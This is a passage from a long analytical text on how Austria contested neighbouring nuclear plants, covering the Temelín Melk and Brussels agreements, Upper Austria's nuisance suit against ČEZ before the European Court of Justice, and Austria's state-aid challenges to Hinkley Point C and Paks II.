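Schüssel and Zeman met again in Brussels on 29 November 2001, where Schüssel agreed to let the Czech Republic close the energy chapter of its EU accession talks in return for safety commitments. The Agence Europe report *Vienna and Prague settle dispute over Temelin* (2001) describes the Commission as the go-between. FAOLEX's *Agreement between Austria and the Czech Republic concerning conclusions of the Milk* (2001) lists the agreement's eight chapters from the version in Austria's official gazette ("Milk" is a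 mistranslation of Melk).

The agreement's first three chapters provide for an information hotline, the early-warning system and an "energy partnership". Chapter IV covers safety and Chapter V the environmental assessment. Nuclear Engineering International counted seven Austrian safety demands, while DW's *Neighbors Agree on Nuclear Power Plant* described 21 safety guidelines. The two numbers probably come from the agreement's two annexes. One covers seven technical subjects, such as pipes and valves, and the other lists 21 measures that the environmental commission had recommended. A later "roadmap" set out meetings at which the Czech side would report progress.

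Chapter VI deals with commercial operation. The plant's managers planned to begin 18 months of trial operation in March 2002, so the agreement did not require a long stop. Chapter VII covers the free movement of goods and publicity in the media, and the deal gave the Czech side a say on possible border blockades. Under the last chapter, on enlargement, Austria stopped holding up the negotiations and let the energy chapter close.

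Schüssel presented the deal as a Czech commitment to the highest possible level of nuclear safety, and Zeman called it a "very reasonable compromise". Verheugen achieved his two aims of freeing the accession talks from the dispute and leaving the Czech Republic to choose its own energy sources. Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party, then part of Austria's governing coalition, had threatened to veto Czech membership unless Temelín closed. More than 900,000 people signed the national petition the party organised for that demand in January 2002. Upper Austria had meanwhile begun its own suit against ČEZ.

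### Why the promises stayed out of court

Austria then tried to attach the Brussels commitments to the Czech accession treaty as a protocol. A protocol is part of the treaty, so the Commission or another member state could have sued the Czech Republic before the European Court of Justice for breaking it. The Court could have considered whether the Czech side had completed a promised analysis or inspection without having to decide how safe a reactor should be.

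The other member states had to agree to the treaty's terms, and some refused at the Copenhagen summit in December 2002. Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration* reports that Schüssel named Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, all of which had nuclear plants. They may have feared setting a precedent for the Court to examine safety at their own reactors. The Czech negotiators also wanted to keep the Court out. The treaty documents therefore contained only a joint declaration in which Austria and the Czech Republic promised to carry out the Melk and Brussels commitments.

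The declaration had some political value. The other EU leaders welcomed it and expected full implementation, so Austria could cite it if the Czech side stopped cooperating. But it added nothing to the technical commitments and set no penalty for non-compliance. A source in Prague told Nuclear Engineering International that Czech officials expected only to report under the roadmap, not to negotiate about safety again.

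Austria also used its best leverage too early, letting the energy chapter close before other governments had agreed to make the commitments enforceable. By December 2002 its only strong remaining threat was to refuse the accession treaty, which would have endangered an enlargement covering ten countries. Austria might have gained more by keeping the chapter open for another year, though Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom could still have refused a protocol.

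The EU did require the closure of other reactors in accession treaties. Lithuania had to close its two reactors at Ignalina, one by the end of 2004 and the other by the end of 2009. Slovakia had to close the two oldest at Bohunice, in 2006 and 2008, and Bulgaria closed four at Kozloduy before it joined in 2007. The EU helped to pay for dismantling. Member states that favoured nuclear power supported these closures because they believed the early Soviet designs could not reach Western safety levels at reasonable cost. WENRA's assessment of Temelín was much more favourable. Existing members could therefore use accession to close reactors they agreed were too dangerous, but Austria could not get Temelín closed, because most of them considered it repairable.

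### After the Czech Republic joined

After the Czech Republic entered the EU in May 2004, it no longer needed Austria's consent, but it stayed in contact. At the first roadmap meeting, SÚJB had confirmed that it would approve a "Superpipe" solution for the steam and water pipes, in which a section meets such strict requirements that regulators treat it as not liable to break. This gave Austria an answer already used in France and Britain, but not one that its experts had accepted in 2001.

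In April 2007 the Czech government dissolved its environmental commission on Temelín because it had finished its work. A Czech news agency then reported that the government regarded the Melk process as over, which the government denied in *The Government has not terminated the Melk Process*. It said ministers would keep honouring the commitments, but that the process was "not a treaty under international law" and so could be neither terminated nor repudiated. The deputy prime minister, Alexandr Vondra, called the information given to Austria "absolutely above-standard" and without real parallel in Europe. He would have preferred to replace the Melk arrangements with an ordinary information agreement, but recognised that Austria was not ready for that.

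The two prime ministers at the time, Mirek Topolánek and Alfred Gusenbauer, initiated a joint parliamentary commission to examine what the Czech side had done. It met four times between July 2007 and June 2008, the last time in Melk. The Government of the Czech Republic's *Parliamentary Commission “Temelín“ Declares Its Mission Completed* (2008) reports that specialists had settled two matters disputed in 2001, the calculated effects of a severe accident and the instructions for handling one. The Austrian side appreciated the Czech experts' willingness to supply the data it requested.

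The question of earthquake risk was only partly resolved, and the commission asked both governments to pay for more research. It wanted some other open issues monitored for as long as the plant operates. It reached no agreement on the law. Austria insisted that the Melk and Brussels texts were binding under international law. The Czech side now described them as bilateral treaties and said it fully complied with them, which is hard to reconcile with its statement of the previous year. If the texts were binding, Austria could at least accuse the Czech Republic of a breach, but it would still have needed a court or tribunal with jurisdiction, which the Copenhagen outcome had not provided.

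Both sides accepted that a state may choose its own energy policy and that its neighbours have a legitimate interest in nuclear safety. That was some progress, since Zeman had started the plant over Austria's objections in 2000. But the agreement did not establish what a licensing state must do if a neighbour is still not satisfied.

### How much came from the accession lever?

Austria's clearest gain from bargaining was access. In October 2000 Zeman refused even to delay the start-up, but two months later he agreed to let Austrian experts question his engineers and to include Austria in an assessment of the whole plant. The change is hard to explain without the blocked chapter and the blocked roads. On the scale of four degrees of say, Austria moved from basic information to consultation, and briefly had more than that because it could withhold something the Czech government wanted.

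The bargaining's effect on the reactor itself is less certain. WENRA had raised the valve question before Melk, and the EU Council had created its working party in July 2000, before the start-up. The Czech Republic described the working party's report as "one of the most important external inputs" to its safety work, so general EU pressure would probably have brought some improvements anyway. Austria kept attention on the disputed items and may have sped up analyses and inspections, but nobody has shown how much this reduced the chance of an accident.

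The arrangements for sharing information lasted longest. The Austrian Parliament's *Protokoll zwischen der Regierung der Republik Österreich und der Regierung der Tschechischen*, the German text of a protocol amending a 1989 agreement between the two countries, opens with the wish to continue implementing the 2001 conclusions. The protocol requires either state to report without delay, and no later than when it begins protecting its own population, an accident that could release radioactive material across their border, according to the Czech text published by the Austrian Parliament. The agreement also provides for the annual meetings listed in SÚJB's *List of Bilateral Cooperation with Neighbouring Countries*. These arrangements survived because they required little of the Czech side and did not restrict its decisions.

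Bargaining of this kind also has a weakness as a general remedy, because Austria's influence depended on Czech plans to join the EU and had little to do with how dangerous Temelín was. Germany, whose Isar 2 reactor was not much farther from Austria, was already a member and needed nothing comparable from Austria. A poorer or smaller neighbour with no veto to trade could face a worse reactor and get no hearing. Austria is now in a similar position over the reactor planned at Temelín. It can no longer delay Czech accession, so it must rely on its treaty right to consultation.

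## Can a neighbour's own courts stop a foreign reactor?

On 31 July 2001, while the Austrian and Czech governments were still negotiating over Temelín, the province of Upper Austria sued ČEZ, the plant's operator, in the regional court in Linz. Other landowners brought similar suits. The case reached the European Court of Justice twice. In 2009 the Court held that Austrian judges could not order ČEZ to modify or close a licensed plant while Austrian law protected licensed plants in Austria from the same kind of order. Temelín's neighbours can still claim compensation, but only once they have suffered damage.

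### The nuisance claim

The province of Upper Austria sued as a landowner, not as a public authority. It owns land about 60 km from Temelín that it uses for farming and crop trials, and an agricultural college stands there. Under paragraph 364(2) of the Austrian Civil Code, an owner can forbid a neighbour's smoke, noise, vibration and similar effects if they exceed normal local levels and significantly interfere with the usual use of the land. A court may prohibit the nuisance altogether or order precautions against it. Upper Austria argued that radiation was such an effect, and that the risk of contamination interfered with the land even without an accident.

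The European Court of Justice recorded that the province wanted ČEZ to end any radiation above the level expected from a nuclear plant run to current recognised technical standards. Failing that, the province wanted ČEZ to end any risk above what such a plant would create. The request about risk was more serious, because very little radiation reaches Austria in normal operation. To grant it, judges in Linz would have had to decide how safe a modern reactor is and whether Temelín fell short. Czech and Austrian experts had just spent months discussing such questions without reaching agreement. The province did not ask outright for closure, but ČEZ might have had to stop the reactors if it could not make the necessary changes.

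Paragraph 364a of the code makes an exception for licensed businesses. If the nuisance comes from a mine or an "officially authorised installation", the affected landowner cannot stop it and can claim only compensation. The landowner does not have to prove fault, and can claim even for damage from causes that the licensing authority did not consider.

The case therefore depended on whether a Czech permit counted as official. Austrian courts had earlier accepted foreign permits if international law allowed the nuisance and the permit conditions were essentially equivalent to Austria's. On 4 April 2006 the Austrian Supreme Court decided that only Austrian permits counted. According to the European Court of Justice, the Supreme Court saw no reason to restrict Austrian landowners' rights purely to protect another country's economy and public interests. After that decision ČEZ could face an injunction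 from which licensed Austrian factories were exempt.

Austrians had already sought an injunction against Czechoslovakia over a nuclear plant. In that 1988 case, Austria's Supreme Court treated building and running a power station as a commercial activity. States cannot usually claim immunity in foreign courts for their commercial activities, so that defence was already weak when Upper Austria sued. By then the operator was also a company, although the Czech state owned 70% of it.

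### The dispute over jurisdiction

The Linz court refused to hear the case in April 2002, partly because it thought examining Temelín's permit would intrude on Czech sovereignty. An appeal court disagreed in September 2003. The Supreme Court then asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the Brussels Convention, a 1968 treaty that determined which country's courts could hear a civil case.

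The Convention normally required people to sue a defendant in its home country. They could also sue over a harmful act in the place where the harm occurred, but only if the defendant was based in a country that belonged to the Convention, and the Czech Republic did not in 2001. For disputes about rights in land, only the courts of the country where the land lay could hear the case, wherever the defendant was based. Upper Austria therefore needed the Court to treat its suit as a dispute about rights in land.

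Advocate General Poiares Maduro, the Court's adviser, leaned towards the province in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Poiares Maduro delivered on 11 January 2006* (2006). He noted that many European legal systems use property law to protect land from a neighbour's interference, and he did not think the Court should turn all such claims into ordinary claims for wrongful harm. When ČEZ, Britain and the Commission objected that most of the evidence was at Temelín, he answered that the affected farmland was in Austria. He accepted that Czech courts might claim the same exclusive power over the land under the reactor. In that case, the court that received the suit first would keep it.

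The Court decided against the province on 18 May 2006, in case C-343/04. It held that a suit to stop a nuisance is not a dispute about who owns land or what ownership includes. The claimant's ownership matters only marginally, since a complaint that the radiation threatened someone's health would raise much the same issues. The Court added that judges would have to establish many of the facts at the power station. The Convention's rule on land therefore did not give the Linz court jurisdiction.

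The ruling left Upper Austria a way to continue. Each country applied its own jurisdiction rules to defendants based outside the Convention countries, so Austrian law might still allow the Linz court to hear the case. The European Court left Austrian judges to decide whether the dispute was a civil matter covered by the Convention. It did not consider whether an injunction would be lawful or whether Czech courts would have to enforce one.

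An order against Temelín would have been hard to enforce. The Czech government later argued that EU rules on enforcing foreign judgments did not apply, because the province had sued before they took effect, and that such an order would in any case violate Czech public policy. Wolf, writing in 2011, thought Czech courts would most probably have refused to enforce it, but the European Court never had to settle the point.

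### The Court's reasoning in 2009

The Linz court suspected that the Supreme Court's decision on foreign permits discriminated against companies from other member states. In March 2008 it sent the European Court questions, 19 by Wolf's count, about the EU's general rules, such as the free movement of goods and the ban on nationality discrimination. Upper Austria asked the Court to reject the questions, partly because of their length. On 27 October 2009, in case C-115/08, the Court's Grand Chamber based its answer on the Euratom Treaty rather than those general rules.

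That choice needed some justification, because the Euratom Treaty has no section on power stations. The European Court of Justice relied on Articles 30 to 39, the treaty's chapter on health. In its 2002 ruling on Euratom's powers, it had refused to separate the protection of the public from the safety of the radiation source. From that and other rulings, it concluded that national permits for nuclear plants fall under the treaty insofar as they protect public health.

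Euratom does not contain a general ban on discrimination by nationality either, but the Court held that the ban in the EC Treaty, then the EU's main economic treaty, expressed a general principle of equality that must also apply under Euratom. The Austrian rule distinguished permits by issuing country and did not mention nationality, but a company running a plant in another member state usually comes from that state, so the effect was the same. The Court had no Austrian nuclear power station to compare with Temelín. It compared ČEZ with the operators of licensed industrial plants in general, because paragraph 364a does not distinguish between industries.

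Unequal treatment can be lawful if there is a good reason for it. The Court did not accept the protection of Austria's economy as a reason. Nor did it accept the protection of life, health, the environment and property, because in its view Euratom's common rules already contributed "precisely and essentially" to protecting them. Refusing to recognise Czech permits was therefore unnecessary and disproportionate.

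The Court described the health chapter as a system of standards and checks. Articles 30 to 33 cover the basic radiation standards. Member states must write these into national law, and the Commission may recommend how to harmonise those laws. Its recommendations can cover reactor design and operation where these affect compliance. Articles 35 and 36 require states to monitor radioactivity continuously and report the results. The Commission may inspect the monitoring equipment, and it carried out checks at Temelín in 2004 and 2005. In an emergency, Article 38 allows the Commission to order a state to keep within the standards. If that state disobeys, any affected state can go straight to the Court.

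Article 37 requires a state to send the Commission data on planned discharges, and this is the duty that matters most directly to neighbours. In a 1988 case about Cattenom, a French plant near Germany and Luxembourg, the Court held that a state must supply the data before it authorises discharges, so that its authorities can still take the Commission's advice into account. But the Commission's opinion is not binding and covers only the accidents described in the data. In its favourable opinion on Temelín, from November 2005, the Commission limited its finding to accidents "of the type and magnitude considered in the General Data". A Czech submission that left out a large release could therefore have received a favourable opinion without anyone assessing that release.

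Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty contains a stronger rule. A state that plans particularly dangerous experiments must get the Commission's consent if they could affect another member state. This requirement does not apply to ordinary power reactors.

The Court also cited the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose preamble makes the state with jurisdiction over a plant responsible for its safety. It pointed as well to the EU's safety reviews before Czech accession, whose favourable result for Temelín depended on further improvements. The Court did not itself examine whether Temelín was safe.

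The ruling required the Linz court to read paragraph 364a, if at all possible, as covering permits from other member states. If Austrian law did not allow that reading, the court had to set aside any rule that would lead to a discriminatory result. Either way, a licensed plant would be protected from an injunction but not from a claim for damages. World Nuclear News' *Austrian courts cannot shut Temelin* reported that courts "have no authority over another member state", which overstates the ruling. The European Court of Justice's German press release, *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-115/08* (2009), said more carefully that Austrian courts must take the Czech operating permit into account.

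### How Maduro weighed the two publics

Poiares Maduro, again the Court's adviser, had proposed a different solution in April 2009. In Wolf's account of the opinion, each side accused the other of failing to consider its interests. Upper Austria complained that it had been excluded from Czech licensing, while the Austrian rule on permits completely ignored the Czech public interest.

Maduro thought Austrian judges should be able to ask whether the Czech permit protected Austrians well enough. They would first check whether Temelín complied with Euratom's safety measures, because those might already take sufficient account of Austrian interests. They would then have to consider what the Czech Republic gained from the plant, and could not base their decision "solely on domestic interests". They could refuse to recognise the permit only if the refusal did not discriminate and had a proper justification,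 such as public health.

This test would have been difficult to apply, because it did not specify how to weigh a Czech household's electricity against an Austrian farmer's risk, and a judge in Linz could easily have given too much weight to local fears. But it need not have led to closure, since Temelín's electricity is worth several hundred million euros a year, far more than the expected yearly damage in Austria at any plausible accident frequency. A court that counted the Czech benefit in full would probably have let the reactors run, though it might have ordered a particular improvement, such as a full test of the disputed steam valves.

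Maduro's test would at least have required someone to examine the risk to Austrians and answer their evidence in public. The Grand Chamber made the permit decisive as long as Austrian permits have the same effect. A court that follows its ruling does not consider the evidence about pipes, valves or earthquakes when deciding whether to grant an injunction.

### Whom does equal treatment protect?

The governments that opposed Upper Austria had substantial arguments. The Czech Republic said that member states must trust each other's permits and inspections, and that a review in Linz would undercut the regulator the Czechs had set up under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Poland argued that every plant had to meet common minimum standards and that neighbours could assess plants through consultation and shared information. France added that the reviews before accession had not called Temelín's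 operation into question.

A practical argument also supports the result. If a court in Linz could set technical conditions for Temelín, so could courts in Bavaria or Slovakia, and their orders might conflict. The strictest court would in effect set the safety standard for the Czech Republic. The same power would allow a Czech court to apply Czech standards to an Austrian chemical works. Companies would probably struggle to plan large investments if any neighbouring court could reopen the licence.

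Schärf (2010) called the Temelín ruling a "milestone decision" in *The Temelín-Judgement of the European Court of Justice*. Wolf agreed that the dispute belonged under Euratom, but he doubted that the Court could simply import a ban on discrimination from another treaty. The governments that wrote Euratom included limited rules against discrimination in its chapter on the nuclear common market, and they may not have wanted a general one. He also thought it undemocratic for judges to create a principle that overrides ordinary treaty law, because elected bodies can hardly correct it.

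This objection has some force, but the Court's answer seems reasonable. The member states had joined both treaties, and it would be odd if they could discriminate against each other's companies in nuclear matters but not in the rest of the economy. The Court also had good reason to suspect the rule, because the Austrian Supreme Court had openly based it on whose economy deserved protection.

Wolf's objection on public health is more persuasive. In a 1992 case about Belgian radiation rules, the Court had held that member states may protect people more strictly than Euratom's basic standards require. Wolf argues that the Court abandoned this principle in the Temelín case without explaining why. One possible answer is that Belgium had set stricter limits for activities under its own control, while Upper Austria wanted to impose requirements on a foreign plant. Austria had also never notified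 the Commission of stricter dose limits, although the directive then in force required it to do so. But the main dispute was about severe accidents, which dose limits for normal operation do not cover.

The weak point in the Court's reasoning is its assumption that the common system already protected Austrians. Euratom had no common limit on the probability of a large release and no body that could refuse a licence. Yet the Court referred to "consistent and effective protection", and the German text uses *lückenlos*, "without gaps". Wolf calls this partly wishful thinking, since governments had spent years blocking stronger European rules on reactor safety. The common rules gave neighbours some protection, but not necessarily enough.

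Treating permits equally can also still leave the people who live near the plants unequally treated. An Austrian beside an Austrian factory loses the right to an injunction, but can vote for the parliament that writes the licensing law and may be able to take part in the procedure. An Austrian near Temelín loses the same right without either opportunity. The Austrian government told the Court that even a domestic permit did not block an injunction if the neighbour had no standing in the licensing procedure, or if there was a serious risk to life or health. On that reading, a judge could have asked whether either exception applied to the Czech permit without discriminating. The Court refused to consider this argument because it had to accept the Linz court's account of Austrian law.

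In injunction cases, the ruling largely binds one state's courts to another state's permit. It protects operators from discrimination but gives neighbours no new protection. The outcome is still defensible, because a regional court in one country is poorly placed to set reactor standards for another. The Court could have given that reason without suggesting that Euratom had already solved the problem.

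### Which claims remain

The ruling concerns injunctions against plants that hold the necessary permits. Neighbours and their governments still have several other legal options, but none gives them a general right to stop a reactor.

| Claimant | Claim | What it could achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian landowner | Compensation from the operator under paragraph 364a | Payment for actual damage, without proof of fault | Available only after the damage |
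| Austrian landowner | Injunction against a plant without the necessary permits | An order to end the nuisance | Temelín has its permits |
| People or authorities abroad | Challenge to a permit in the licensing state's courts | Review of whether the authority followed the law | National law decides who may sue |
| Austria | Request to revise Euratom's basic standards | Examination by the Commission | The Council can refuse the change |
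| Austria | Suit against the licensing state in the European Court of Justice | A finding that it broke Euratom law | Austria must prove a specific breach |
| Austria | Suit against the Commission or Council | Review of an unlawful act or failure to act | A national reactor licence is not an EU act |

Poiares Maduro thought that Austrian courts might have jurisdiction over compensation claims under the EU rules that replaced the Brussels Convention, since Austria and the Czech Republic now both apply them. He did not think the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability governed the case, because Austria is not a party to either. A claimant would still have to prove that Temelín caused the damage and collect the money from ČEZ, which might not be able to pay everyone after a very large radioactive release.

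In the Cattenom case, the German state of Saarland and other opponents went to an administrative court in the licensing state, France, to contest the plant's permits for radioactive discharges. Their claim concerned whether France had followed the required procedure, and the court asked the European Court about Article 37. Suing in the licensing state avoids having to enforce a foreign judgment, but judges there usually review only whether the authority acted lawfully.

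Austria itself might also invoke the principle of energy solidarity in Article 194 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In 2019 the EU's General Court relied on this principle when it held that the Commission had to consider Poland's interests before allowing greater use of OPAL, a gas pipeline in Germany. oEnergetice.cz's *Impact of CJEU ruling on OPAL pipeline* speculated that a broad reading could require the Czech Republic to take Austrian interests into account before building a new reactor at Dukovany. That would extend the ruling considerably, because the case concerned a Commission decision about gas, not a national nuclear licence. Even if the courts accepted it, the Czech Republic would not necessarily have to abandon the reactor after considering Austria's interests.

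## Why did Austria lose over Hinkley Point C and win over Paks II?

Austria lost over Hinkley Point C, a British plant, because it argued in the EU courts that nuclear power itself should not receive public money, and EU law lets each state decide that for itself. It won over Paks II, a Hungarian plant, because the European Commission had approved the subsidy without properly checking whether Hungary was allowed to give a Russian company the building contract with no tender. The courts did not consider in either case how much risk the reactors imposed on Austrians.

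### Why attack the money?

Under Article 194(2), each member state may choose nuclear power, so Austria cannot ask an EU court to forbid a neighbour's reactor. But it can go to court over state aid, which is public support to a firm. EU law forbids aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member states, unless an exception applies. A government must notify the Commission of planned aid and may not pay it until the Commission approves. That approval is an EU act, and any member state can ask the EU courts to annul it without proving that the aid harms it. Austria had no such right over Temelín's licence because the licence was a Czech act.

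Blocking the aid can also block the plant, since few companies will build a reactor entirely at their own risk. *The General Court confirms the decision by which the Commission approved the aid* (2018), a press release from the General Court of the European Union on Hinkley Point C, lists what deters investors: high initial costs, long construction, decades of operation before the investment pays back, uncertain electricity prices and the cost of dismantling. In the Paks II case, the Commission told the judges that a commercial investor would not have earned enough and that the project would not have gone ahead without Hungarian aid.

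*The Common European Interest and the Environmental Impact of State Aid* (2020), a commentary from the specialist legal publisher Lexxion, calls it "exceedingly rare" for one member state to challenge the approval of another's aid. Governments may hold back because most of them subsidise something themselves.

### The two-part test

Both cases depended on Article 107(3)(c) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Commission approve aid that helps to develop an economic activity or a region, provided that the aid does not affect trading conditions so badly that it goes against the common interest. To assess that second condition, the Commission compares the benefits of the aid with its harm to the internal market and asks whether the aid is necessary and no larger than it needs to be.

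Austria based an argument on the words "common interest". If aid had to serve an aim that Europeans share, a technology that several member states reject could hardly qualify. The Commission had encouraged this reading in one of its own documents, which described a method whose first step was to check whether the aid pursued "a well-defined objective of common interest".

### What Britain offered at Hinkley Point C

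Hinkley Point C is on the Somerset coast, about 1,000 km from Austria, roughly as far as Chernobyl is. Its future operator, NNB Generation, is a subsidiary of the French electricity company EDF. On 8 October 2014 the Commission approved three forms of British support for it.

A "contract for difference" fixes the price the plant earns for its electricity, in this case at £92.50 per megawatt-hour in 2012 money, rising with inflation, for 35 years. When the market price is lower, the operator receives the difference, and when it is higher, the operator pays the difference back. At a market price of £60 in 2012 money, the operator would receive £32.50 per megawatt-hour, or about £800 million a year if the plant produced 25 million megawatt-hours. Low Carbon Contracts, a company set up for the purpose, makes the payments and recovers the cost from all licensed electricity suppliers.

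Under the second measure, Britain promised to compensate the investors if it shut the plant early for political reasons. The Commission counted as aid only the investors' special contractual right to get the money quickly and securely. It did not count the compensation itself, since that followed from existing principles of British and EU law.

Third, Britain guaranteed up to £17 billion of the bonds that NNB Generation planned to issue. If the company could not pay its lenders, the British state would. Lenders usually accept a lower interest rate with such a guarantee, and interest is a large part of a nuclear plant's cost.

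### Austria's arguments in 2018

Austria asked the General Court, which hears such cases first, to annul the approval, and lost on every point. The judgment in case T-356/15 came on 12 July 2018 and ran to 736 paragraphs, according to Lexxion's *The Compatibility of State Aid with the Internal Market*.

| Austria's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Promoting nuclear power is not in the common interest | The aim must be a public one, but other member states need not share it |
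| The technology is not new | The law does not require innovation, and the design is more advanced than the plants it replaces |
| The state had no need to intervene | The market offered no adequate protection against the risks of nuclear investment |
| The aid is disproportionate | Nobody could realistically build comparable wind capacity in the same time |
| The harm outweighs the benefit | The Commission made no obvious error, since the plant would only prevent a steep fall in nuclear power's share |
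| The Commission failed to classify the aid properly as investment or operating aid | Aid that meets the treaty's conditions is lawful whichever it is |
| Britain should have held a tender | Britain was subsidising a company, not buying a plant |

Britain had promised NNB Generation money if it built the plant and supplied electricity, but could not require it to do either. The General Court therefore saw no public contract that had to be put out to tender. The tender question became important later at Paks II, where the arrangement was different because the Hungarian state was paying for two reactors from a builder it had already chosen.

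Austria also relied on four principles of EU environmental policy: environmental protection, precaution, sustainability and "polluter pays". The General Court held that the Commission did not have to count damage to these principles among the negative effects of the aid. Part of its reasoning, which Lexxion quotes, was that environmental protection is not itself a component of the internal market. The court also thought that using the principles to prevent aid for a nuclear plant would conflict with the Euratom Treaty.

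### Environmental law applies, but the principles do not count

Austria appealed to the European Court of Justice, which can review only points of law. The court dismissed the appeal on 22 September 2020 (case C-594/18 P) and ordered Austria to pay the Commission's costs. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice confirms the Commission decision approving United Kingdom aid* (2020), notes that no earlier case had settled whether building a nuclear power station could benefit from aid under Article 107(3)(c).

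The judges went further than the General Court and held that Article 107(3)(c) does not require aid to pursue a common objective. The Commission's own method document could not add that requirement. The neighbouring paragraph of the treaty does include it for important projects of common European interest, but Britain had not relied on that paragraph. The aid met the first condition of Article 107(3)(c) because it would develop an economic activity, the generation of nuclear electricity.

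Austria lost on the environment even though the Court accepted its legal point that the General Court had been wrong to treat Euratom as a barrier to environmental law. According to the key paragraphs reproduced in *CJEU Case C-594/18 P / Judgment*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the Commission must check that the subsidised activity does not break EU environmental rules. If it finds a breach, it must refuse the aid "without any other form of examination", whatever the benefit to energy supply.

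However, the Court distinguished between breaking a rule and being in tension with a principle. It held that the four principles could not rule out aid for nuclear plants "in all circumstances", because Article 194(2) does not exclude nuclear power from a state's choice of energy sources. Once the Commission had checked for breaches of environmental law, the second condition required it to consider only the effects on competition and on trade between member states, not any harm to those principles.

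The Commission must therefore consider sales lost by a rival power company, but need not consider a slight chance of contamination in Austria. Austria had also asked it to consider whether approval would encourage more subsidised reactors elsewhere. The Court rejected this argument too, because the Commission must assess the aid in front of it and cannot speculate about precedents.

The result is defensible, partly because the officials who assess subsidies are mostly economists and competition lawyers, with no particular expertise in judging how often a reactor will release caesium. If they had to weigh each neighbour's view of nuclear power, a government that needed to subsidise an energy source could lose its right under Article 194(2) to choose it. The article would then protect only countries rich enough to need no aid. France could also use the same argument against Austrian aid for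 a technology that France disliked.

Environmental law does not cover everything the subsidy decision leaves out. The EU has no common limit on the probability of a large radioactive release, so a reactor can comply with every environmental rule and still impose a risk that its neighbours consider excessive. Neither the Commission's check for breaches nor any other part of its procedure would detect such a risk.

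Lexxion criticises the judgment on different grounds. It argues that the treaty provisions on the environment are too general for anyone to say with confidence that nuclear aid contradicts them, but it doubts the Court's reasoning on proportionality. That reasoning relied heavily on Britain's right to choose its energy mix and on the findings of the Commission and the General Court. A state may have a right to choose nuclear power even if its particular choice is disproportionate. Lexxion reasonably asks whether the Court meant to exempt that choice from the proportionality test altogether.

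### Who took sides

Other member states may join such a case to support one side. In both disputes, only Luxembourg joined Austria.

| Case | With Austria | With the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point C, General Court | Luxembourg | Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, United Kingdom |
| Hinkley Point C, Court of Justice | Luxembourg | Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, United Kingdom |
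| Paks II, General Court | Luxembourg | Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, United Kingdom |
| Paks II, Court of Justice | Luxembourg | Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Poland |

The Commission's supporters all had reactors or, in Poland's case, plans to build them. Germany's absence from the case is more surprising, because it was closing its own nuclear plants. Rüchardt (2020), in *Hinkley Point C*, and Lexxion both remark on it. Germany may have stayed out because it gives more state aid to green energy than any other member state, and so gains from a rule that lets governments subsidise the sources they prefer, whether wind farms or reactors. Rüchardt calls the judgment a "farewell gift" from the departing United Kingdom to the energy policies of the remaining members.

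### How Hungary arranged Paks II

Paks is on the Danube south of Budapest, less than 200 km from Austria. Four Soviet-designed reactors already run there, and Hungary wants to add two VVER-1200s. In January 2014 the Hungarian and Russian governments agreed that each would name a state-controlled organisation to carry out the project. Russia named Nizhny Novgorod Engineering, a builder that belongs to the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. Hungary named Paks II, a state-owned company that would receive the finished reactors free of charge and operate them.

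The financing for Paks II was tied to its builder. Russia offered a loan of up to €10 billion, which Hungary could spend only on designing, building and starting up the two reactors, and Hungary added €2.5 billion from its own budget. The Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment, *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2025), describes how payment would work. The Paks II company, which was receiving the aid, would never hold most of the money. As each stage of construction was completed, it would ask a Russian state bank to pay 80% of the bill directly to the builder and the Hungarian debt agency to pay the other 20%.

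Hungary notified the Commission of the aid in May 2015. EU procurement law normally requires a public body to let companies compete for such a contract, but makes an exception when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work. The Commission examined the contract award in a separate procedure against Hungary for a possible breach of EU law, accepted that the exception applied, and closed the case. It then approved the aid on 6 March 2017, subject to conditions. It considered that it did not have to examine the choice of builder in the aid decision, because that choice could not further distort the electricity market.

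Austria sued in February 2018 and lost in the General Court on 30 November 2022 (case T-101/18). The court defined the aid narrowly, as giving Paks II two reactors for free, and treated how Hungary had obtained them as an earlier matter. It reasoned that a different builder would not have changed what Paks II received, and that Austria had not shown that anyone else would have offered better terms.

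### Why the approval fell

On 11 September 2025, in case C-59/23 P, the European Court of Justice annulled the General Court's judgment and the Commission's approval. In February, Advocate General Laila Medina had recommended setting the judgment aside, according to *The EU Court of Justice Overturns State Aid for Paks II*, by the Hungarian energy policy group Energiaklub.

The judges first corrected the General Court's definition of the aid. Hungary had notified the "development of two new nuclear reactors", and the €12.5 billion paid mainly for building them. Because construction was necessary to the purpose of the aid and Hungary was financing it, the General Court could not exclude it from the definition.

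The judges then asked whether the direct award was "inextricably linked" to the aid. Under earlier case law, the Commission must examine a feature of the aid against other EU law if it cannot assess that feature separately from the aid, but it may ignore features that the aid does not need in order to work. This distinction was meant to keep state aid procedures manageable. Here the Russian loan, the staged payments and the named builder were part of one arrangement, and the aid could not have operated as Hungary had designed it without the direct award. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission's decision to approve aid* (2025) adds that an open tender can affect both the cost and the properties of what is built, and therefore the size of the advantage that a company receives.

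As a fallback, the Commission argued that the award was lawful. Its approval decision devoted a single recital to the point, referring to the closed procedure against Hungary and to the article containing the exception. The Court found this inadequate. The Commission has discretion to close such a procedure, and closing it does not prove that the state obeyed the law, which only the Court can decide. The recital did not describe the evidence or the method behind the conclusion. It also relied on a 2014 directive, although the Commission told the Court at the hearing that a 2004 directive governed the contract. The Commission had given the General Court a fuller explanation during the case, but an institution cannot normally repair a badly reasoned decision after someone has sued.

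The Court did not decide whether Hungary had broken procurement law or settle the dispute over its choice of the Russian design. A new decision might conclude that Hungary had not broken the law. The Commission had argued that only the Russian company could supply the technology in 2014, and said its own energy experts and research centre had confirmed that the VVER-1200 was technically unique. Austria suspected that Hungary had written its requirements to fit the Russian design in order to get the Russian loan.

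Reactor safety did come up in the argument over the missing tender, where neither side discussed what an accident would do in Austria. The Commission justified the lack of one by telling the judges that only reactors of the Russian type suited the Paks site, "if only for safety reasons". Austria replied that the safety requirements themselves might have been tailored to one supplier.

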